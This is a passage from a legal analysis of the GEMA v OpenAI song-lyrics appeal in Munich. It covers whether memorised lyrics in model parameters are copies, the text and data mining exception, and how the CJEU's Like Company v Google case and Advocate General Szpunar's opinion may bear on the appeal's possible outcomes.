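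The Regional Court could refuse GEMA's request for a reference because its ruling was open to appeal. The Higher Regional Court can also refuse, since the losing side can still try to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The duty to refer would fall on the Federal Court, which would have trouble relying on the third exception because the Regional Court acknowledged that lawyers disagree about copies in models and that no supreme court had settled the scope of the mining exception. A party that thinks the Federal Court has wrongly refused a reference can complain to Germany's constitutional court, which intervenes only if the refusal was untenable.

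The Higher Regional Court must therefore choose between referring the question to the EU court now and leaving it to the Federal Court. An early reference could save years if the case would reach the EU court anyway. But the EU court does not investigate the facts itself, so the Munich judges should first settle whether the models had memorised the lyrics. They could then ask whether a model's parameters count as a reproduction of a protected text if a simple question can recover the text from them, and whether the text and data mining exception covers that reproduction.

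The judges could also stay the case and wait for the ruling in *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian case about Google's chatbot. According to the CJEU press release on that case, a preliminary ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar problem. Whether waiting would help depends on how similar the two cases are.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, which earn money from advertising. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023, one of the portals reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The chatbot's answer mentioned a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment, but the article mentioned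 neither.

Like Company's lawsuit against Google's Irish company covers the period from 13 June 2023 to 31 May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive, which covers the online use of press publications by internet services, and it confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company argues that Gemini's answers replace visits to its website, and that training falls outside the mining exception because it causes economic harm and is not scientific research. The argument about scientific research is weak, since Article 4 allows mining for any purpose.

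The Budapest court referred four questions. Two concern whether training a language model reproduces press publications and, if so, whether the mining exception allows it. The other two concern whether the chatbot's answers reproduce the publications or make them available to the public.

Verfassungsblog (2025) expected the case to determine the future of advanced AI training in the EU, but Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the link between the mining question and the facts "spurious at best". The sceptical view has been right so far. Advocate General Szpunar recommends that the judges decline to answer both training questions, because there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles and because he does not regard training as an online use of them.

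Szpunar nevertheless gave his views on training, though he reserves the right to refine some of them in future cases. As a rule, he would allow training under the text and data mining exception. He also thinks that the general limits on copyright exceptions, which protect a work's normal exploitation and the right holder's legitimate interests, do not require a narrower reading of that exception.

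*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out two conditions. Developers must have lawful access, so they may not use obviously illegal sources, such as piracy sites, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt for this purpose, and even a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

In assessing a chatbot's answers, Szpunar distinguishes facts from the way an article expresses them. A chatbot may repeat the facts, but it can infringe the reproduction right if it gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test, and Szpunar thinks Google seems to have taken appropriate measures. The Hungarian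 court would make the final decision on both.

The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) gives 10 March 2025 as the date of the decision to refer the case, and the hearing took place exactly a year later, according to IP Helpdesk (2026). The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the ruling. If Munich made a reference in mid-2027 and it moved at the same pace, the opinion would come in early 2029 and the judgment after that.

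### What the Hungarian case can settle for Munich

The Hungarian case concerns Google's chatbot, which fetches articles from the web, whereas the lyrics in GEMA's case came from the model itself. The Hungarian case is therefore more likely to help the court assess the outputs than the copies in the model's parameters.

| Question in Munich | What the EU court may say in *Like Company* |
|---|---|
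| Had the models memorised the lyrics? | Nothing, because this is for the German courts |
| Is a memorised text a copy? | Probably nothing, if it follows Szpunar on the training questions |
| Does the mining exception cover copies left in a model? | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
| When does an answer infringe? | An answer for press publications, which may not carry over to lyrics |
| Is the provider responsible for the answer? | Probably the most useful guidance |
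| Does putting a text online imply consent? | Possibly a clear no |

Neither of Szpunar's reasons for setting aside the training questions applies in Munich. OpenAI accepts that it trained on the lyrics, and the ordinary reproduction right is not limited to online uses. A reference from the Higher Regional Court would therefore give the EU judges a real dispute about memorisation, which the Hungarian court could not offer them.

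OpenAI will still welcome Szpunar's view of training, but the Regional Court had already accepted that the exception applies to training in principle. The CJEU press release summarises his position on using works to train a model but does not mention lasting copies, which OpenAI also needs the exception to cover. His view is harder to reconcile with paragraph 209 of the Regional Court's ruling, which would exclude training itself from the exception if nobody can prevent memorisation.

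The two conditions could matter if the Higher Regional Court extended the exception to memorised lyrics. Excluding only obviously illegal sources would help OpenAI, since a fan's lyrics page is not obviously a piracy site. The condition on terms of use would help GEMA, because its reservation was in a legal notice, although crawlers on other websites would not have encountered that notice.

Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open consent to chatbots using them. He reasoned that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results. OpenAI made much the same argument as Google about the lyrics.

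In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) thinks this undermines Szpunar's claim elsewhere in the opinion that publishers can bargain from a strong position because chatbots need their articles. A publisher can't easily walk away if it would lose most of its readers by doing so. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The criticism is fair, and songwriters are in an even weaker position when other people's websites publish their lyrics. But Schrepel's objection is to the economics and does not show that the legal tests are wrong.

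The test for infringing answers could help OpenAI if German courts applied it to lyrics. Someone who gets nearly all of "Atemlos" from ChatGPT doesn't need to look it up elsewhere, but someone who gets four real lines of "Männer" followed by invented ones still needs the original, even if they don't realise it. OpenAI could therefore argue that the partly invented answers do not infringe.

The test of whether a chatbot's answer replaces the original publication probably should not be applied to song lyrics. It suits the press publishers' right because that right protects the investment in a publication. Copyright in a song protects the writer's creative choices, and the EU court has already adopted recognisability as the test for that in *Mio*. The guidance on who is responsible for an answer should carry over more easily, because OpenAI and Google both run chatbots whose answers depend on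 what users ask.

### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | The bans | Damages | Other AI companies in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld in full | Both remain | For the models and the outputs | A filter does not make a model with memorised texts lawful |
| Upheld for outputs only | The ban on the models falls | For the outputs | Good filters become the main way to comply |
| Overturned in full | Both fall | None | Depends on the court's reasons |
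| Referred to Luxembourg | Both remain for now | No final decision | Uncertainty for perhaps two more years, then an answer for the whole EU |
| Further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice | The appeal ruling applies for now | No final decision | National guidance, probably after a reference |

A complete reversal is the least likely result, because OpenAI would have to win on both the models and the outputs. The ban on outputs will probably survive for most of the songs. The appeal judges could easily take a different view of "Männer" without changing much else.

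The ban on the models is more vulnerable because it depends on unsettled law. If it were overturned, OpenAI could keep models 4 and 4o as they are and block the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would also have less to disclose and less to pay for. GEMA's damages would depend on how often ChatGPT had returned the lyrics, and GEMA could no longer seek a fee for the lyrics' presence in the models.

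If OpenAI won, the effect on other companies would depend on the court's reasons. A finding that GEMA had not proved memorisation would help only OpenAI, because another claimant could bring better evidence. A ruling that a memorised text is not legally a copy would help every developer. If the judges held that the mining exception covers such copies, developers would benefit only for works they had accessed lawfully and whose right holders had not opted out.

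If GEMA wins the appeal, it will have much less reason not to enforce the bans, because if the Federal Court of Justice later overturned the appeal ruling, GEMA would generally have to return only what it had gained, not pay for all the damage that enforcement had caused. OpenAI could still ask that court to suspend enforcement, but the threat of fines would be far more serious than it has been since November 2025.

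Either side would need permission to appeal further to the Federal Court. The Higher Regional Court must grant it if the case raises a legal question of fundamental importance, which this one clearly does. If it refuses, the losing party can ask the Federal Court directly, as long as more than €25,000 is at stake. The Federal Court would rely on the Higher Regional Court's factual findings, so the current appeal is probably OpenAI's last chance to change the findings on how its models work.

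German court rulings formally bind only the parties, but lower courts usually follow the Federal Court of Justice. The Munich Regional Court would also be unlikely to ignore its appeal court. The Suno case could go to the same appeal judges.

The parties could also settle. OpenAI might take a licence and withdraw its appeal, which would make the Regional Court's ruling final for these nine songs. Other developers would then have no higher-court decision on whether a model can be a copy until another case produced one.
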